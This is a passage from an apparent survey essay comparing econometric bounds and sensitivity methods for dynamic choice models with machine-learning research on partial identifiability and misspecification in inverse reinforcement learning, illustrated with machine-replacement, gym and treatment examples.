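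These ranges treat the estimated choice probabilities as exact. To allow for sampling error, the researcher tests each candidate value of the outcome. Among the rewards that satisfy the assumptions and produce that value, the researcher finds those that best fit the observed choices. If even the best fit is poor, either the candidate is wrong or the sample is unrepresentative. The researcher repeats the calculation on many small subsamples to judge how poor a fit chance alone could produce. The confidence interval contains every candidate whose fit is no worse than chance could plausibly explain.

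Subsamples are necessary because the ordinary bootstrap, which redraws samples of the full size, can fail when inequalities limit the rewards. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that their intervals have the right coverage in large samples, even when an inequality is close to binding. For the exporters, the 90 per cent intervals under all the assumptions are 13.5 to 18.0 for revenue subsidies, 11.0 to 13.7 for fixed costs and 5.0 to 13.6 for entry costs. These intervals overlap, so even the confirmed ranking is uncertain. More data would narrow them only as far as the ranges in the table.

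### Sets of feasible rewards

Machine learning researchers have their own theory of what to do when many rewards fit. They call the set of such rewards the feasible set. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated the whole set as the thing to estimate. With horizon H, required accuracy ε and permitted failure probability δ, they proved that any method needs on the order of

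H³|S||A|(|S| + log(1/δ))/ε²

samples. They also showed that sampling every state and action equally often is enough, up to logarithmic factors.

Recorded data may never visit some states, so the feasible set may be impossible to learn exactly. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes a 2024 solution that estimates the tightest learnable subset and superset of the feasible set. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) also calls the feasible set "unstable", because changing the expert's action in a single state can shrink it from a continuum of rewards to one reward, or the reverse. This happens when the expert is strictly optimal. Under softmax choice, the set is log π plus the shaping subspace, so it shifts gradually as the choice probabilities change.

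A set of rewards is hard to use until someone calculates what it implies. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, come closest to the economists' bounds. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, finds the largest and smallest difference in total reward between two given policies over the feasible set. It reports the midpoint and gives half the width as the greatest possible error. In their illustration, Alice values three kinds of object on a road, and the learner has six pieces of evidence about her preferences. The true difference between the two policies is 0.39. The evidence is consistent with anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm reports 0.2 with an error of at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward that fits the evidence could give an error of 1.64.

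Unlike the econometric method, Rob-ReL compares policies that are fixed in advance, so it does not predict how Alice would change her behaviour in a new environment. Its guarantee gives roughly how many samples are enough for a chosen accuracy. An engineer deciding whether a transferred reward is safe to use would often want the econometric method's confidence interval instead, which measures how uncertain an answer is given the sample in hand.

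An economist can report a range, but an engineer who deploys an agent has to choose a policy for it to follow. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing methods by how they make this choice. Most pick any reward that fits, with no guarantee that it is the right one. Others minimize the worst possible loss, which can be too cautious and hard to compute. Some minimize the average loss, which requires weights on the rewards. Even equal weights on all rewards between −1 and 1 make some expert policies more likely than others before anyone has seen the data. Lazzati and Metelli derive weights without this bias and show that the resulting policy is the best one for the average reward in the set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) continues this line of work by estimating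 feasible sets from imperfect demonstrations.

### What if the shocks are not Gumbel?

The calculations so far assume that the observer knows the distribution of the taste shocks. The observer uses this assumption first to infer rewards from choices and then to predict new choices from those rewards.

The predicted effect of the subsidy of 1 for each replacement can depend heavily on the assumed shock distribution. Without the subsidy, the owner replaces a quarter of machines. Under Gumbel shocks, the subsidy raises this to 47.5 per cent. If the difference between the two shocks is normal with the same variance, the prediction is 45 per cent. If that difference may have any distribution with the same mean and variance, the rate could be anywhere from 25 to nearly 100 per cent, because past choices do not show how often the owner kept a machine but would have replaced it with the subsidy.

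*Rationalizable Counterfactual Choice Probabilities in Dynamic Binary Choice Processes* (Tang, 2009) gives a way to calculate such ranges when there are two actions. The method picks candidate choice probabilities for the period after the policy and checks whether any reward and shock distribution could produce both these and the observed ones. At given probabilities, the shock distribution affects behaviour only through a few numbers per state, such as the cut-off at which the owner switches actions. The conditions for optimal behaviour are linear in these numbers and the rewards. Many further assumptions are also linear, such as a ranking of states from better to worse or shocks that do not depend on the state. A linear programme can therefore check each candidate. Andriy Norets and Tang developed this approach further in their 2014 article.

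The 2009 paper also contains a result similar to Cao and colleagues' machine learning theorem on two environments, which came twelve years later. Tang showed that when the transitions vary for reasons unrelated to the reward, a two-action model becomes testable and the reward is identified without arbitrarily fixing either action's reward.

Allowing every distribution may be too cautious, since few researchers think their assumption is completely wrong. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (Christensen and Connault, 2019) finds the smallest and largest predictions from distributions that fit the data and lie within a chosen statistical divergence of the assumed one. The search covers infinitely many distributions, but for given rewards and values it reduces to a convex problem with a few unknowns. As the allowed divergence grows, the range of predictions approaches the range obtained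 by allowing any distribution. A researcher can use this method to report how wrong the Gumbel assumption would have to be before a conclusion changed.

The closest machine learning work concerns misspecified behaviour models. In 2021, Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied what happens when the observer is wrong about which options the demonstrator had. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examined more generally how much a demonstrator's real behaviour can differ from the assumed model before the inferred reward becomes misleading. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave necessary and sufficient conditions for each standard model. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) added results on small changes in the observed policy and on wrong parameter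 values.

Their approach covers mistakes that a different shock distribution cannot represent. In an example from *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025), a person can pay 1 to join a gym, lose 16 by exercising one period later, and gain 30 the period after that. The person uses hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t periods away the weight 1/(1 + t) and often describes people better than a constant discount factor. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. After joining, exercise is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so someone who did not foresee this change of mind would pay the fee and go home. An observer who assumed a constant discount factor, and knew that going home earns nothing, would have to conclude that the person enjoys paying the fee. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, the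 behaviour of such people does not reveal enough to find the best policy for them.

These theorems establish whether a behaviour model is robust to a given kind of error. Christensen and Connault's method instead takes a data set and a planned use of the reward, and returns a range of predictions. Someone transferring a learned reward to new conditions could use the theorems to choose a behaviour model and the range to see how much that choice affects the predictions.

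### Separating types before estimating rewards

A replacement rate of 25 per cent may be an average over owners who behave differently. Suppose that half of the owners replace 10 per cent of their machines each period and the other half replace 40 per cent, whatever the machine's age. Data from a single period cannot distinguish these owners from a population in which everyone replaces 25 per cent. But a subsidy of 1 would raise the two types' rates to 23 and 64 per cent, an average of 44, while it would raise the rate of identical owners to 47.5.

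Magnac and Thesmar had shown that the average behaviour of two types cannot separate them. An observer can separate them by following the same owners over time. The share of owners who replace is 25 per cent in one given period, 8.5 per cent in both of two given periods, and 3.25 per cent in all of three. If everyone were the same, the last two figures would be 6.25 and 1.56 per cent. The three shares depend on three unknowns, the size of the first group and the two replacement rates. The resulting equations have only one solution, apart from which group is labelled first, so the observer can recover both rates without assuming anything about rewards.

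Kasahara and Shimotsu proved results of this kind for permanent types in general dynamic models. Hu and Shum (2008), in *Nonparametric Identification of Dynamic Models with Unobserved State Variables*, extended them to a hidden variable that changes over time, such as road conditions or Harold Zurcher's health. Their method needs five periods of data. Given the data from the two middle periods, earlier and later observations are related only through the hidden variable, so the researcher can use that relationship to infer how behaviour depends on the hidden variable.

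The method requires that last period's hidden variable affect today's data only through today's hidden variable or last period's observed events. Later behaviour must also vary enough with the hidden variable to distinguish its values. This second requirement fails if the hidden variable is continuous but everything in the data is discrete.

For the bus engines, such a method could relax the assumption that shocks are independent over time, which Rust's test rejected for most of the buses. Once the researcher knows each type's choice probabilities and transitions, all the earlier results apply to each type separately. Kalouptsidi and colleagues note that the same is true of their bounds.

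Machine learning researchers call this problem inverse reinforcement learning with multiple intentions. In 2011, Babes and co-authors grouped demonstrations with an algorithm that alternates between assigning each one to an intention and refitting a reward for each intention. Other methods treat each demonstrator's reward as a draw from a common distribution. These methods estimate the groups and the rewards together, so a wrong assumption about the form of the reward can also put people in the wrong groups. The econometric approach avoids this by finding the groups first. It would suit many reward learners because a demonstration already records one person over several periods, but it would not work for collections of single choices by anonymous people.

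### Prices and stated beliefs

Bounds and sensitivity checks show how much depends on an assumption. Data from outside the model can show whether the assumption is true.

Prices are one source, as in Kalouptsidi and colleagues' test of zero restrictions with farmland sales. In the new-or-old machine example, normalizing replacement rewards to zero implies that owners value new and old machines equally, whereas the true rewards imply that a new one is worth 1 more. Prices in a used-machine market would show the difference, provided they equal what owners think the machines are worth. The researcher would also have to convert money into the units of the taste shocks, which can be done using a past subsidy. If a subsidy of $500 lowered the log odds of keeping by 1, then one unit is worth $500, and a new machine should sell for $500 more than an old one.

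Stated beliefs can also test the assumption that the decision maker knows the true transitions. In the earlier example, the owner had not noticed the better maintenance, so an observer who used the true transitions wrongly concluded that ageing costs nothing. Asking the owner how many new machines will stay new would expose the error. Using the stated belief instead of the true probability, the observer would see that the owner believed the two environments were identical, so the second one provided no information about the reward.

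In machine learning, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies the opposite case, in which the observer knows what an agent wants but not what it believes. The paper calls an agent grounded if its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where the observer watches it. This is the economists' rational expectations, limited to one environment. Even a grounded agent can be unpredictable in other environments. In the paper's example, an AI system chooses between two treatments and has learned the effects of both correctly. If patients then start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure, everything the observer has seen is consistent with the system expecting the second treatment to be better by as much as 0.8 or worse by as much as 0.4, on an outcome scale from 0 to 1.

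Bellot and colleagues derive a condition under which an observer can rule out at least one action. They build on bounds that Charles Manski published in 1990. Bellot and colleagues' bounds hold the person's reward fixed, while Kalouptsidi and colleagues' hold the person's beliefs fixed. If the observer is uncertain about both, the range of possible predictions would be wider than either method gives.

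### The machine learning reply

Econometric tools such as bounds on the reward are useful when a learned reward is applied under new conditions, where the feasible rewards imply different behavior. They are also useful when the reward itself is the result, as in a study of what patients or drivers value. Much of this may be unnecessary when the aim is imitation, because the learned reward then need not match the demonstrator's real preferences, as Skalse and Abate point out. Bounds on the reward would be wide in that case, but irrelevant.

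Another reply is that engineers often know the dynamics. A robot's simulator supplies the transition matrices, so nobody has to estimate them. If the demonstrator is a planning algorithm that uses the same simulator, its beliefs about the dynamics match the simulator's, and there is no need to test them. But knowing the transitions does not remove the potential. In the maintenance example, the researcher knew both sets of transitions and could still only place the replacement rate for old machines between 25 and 44 per cent. A person steering a robot by hand may also misjudge how it will move, even if the simulator is accurate.

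The objection about scale is the most serious. Kalouptsidi and colleagues count 270 unknown rewards and new choice probabilities in Rust's bus model, which has 90 mileage levels and two actions, and 720 in a recent study of environmental enforcement. The route model in Google Maps has 360 million parameters. Kalouptsidi and colleagues' procedure also estimates choice probabilities by counting how often people take each action in each state, which is impossible when the state is a camera image that never recurs. van der Laan and colleagues' confidence intervals work on such data, but only after a normalization has selected one reward.

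Still, a large model does not always produce a large range of possible predictions. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that if the reward has a known parametric form and a policy changes only a few of its parameters by given proportions, the set of possible predictions has at most as many dimensions as there are changed parameters. If a policy cuts one cost parameter by a tenth, the possible predictions therefore lie along a curve, however many other parameters the reward has.

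A researcher with a neural network can also do a rough version of the exercise by retraining under several defensible reference rewards and comparing the predictions. The spread understates the full range, but it can show that a prediction depends on the choice of reference reward. The reference rewards must differ in ways that can change the prediction. For the machine, the prediction is the same whether the reward for keeping or the reward for replacing is set to zero, so the comparison also needs a reference reward under which replacement costs more for an old machine.
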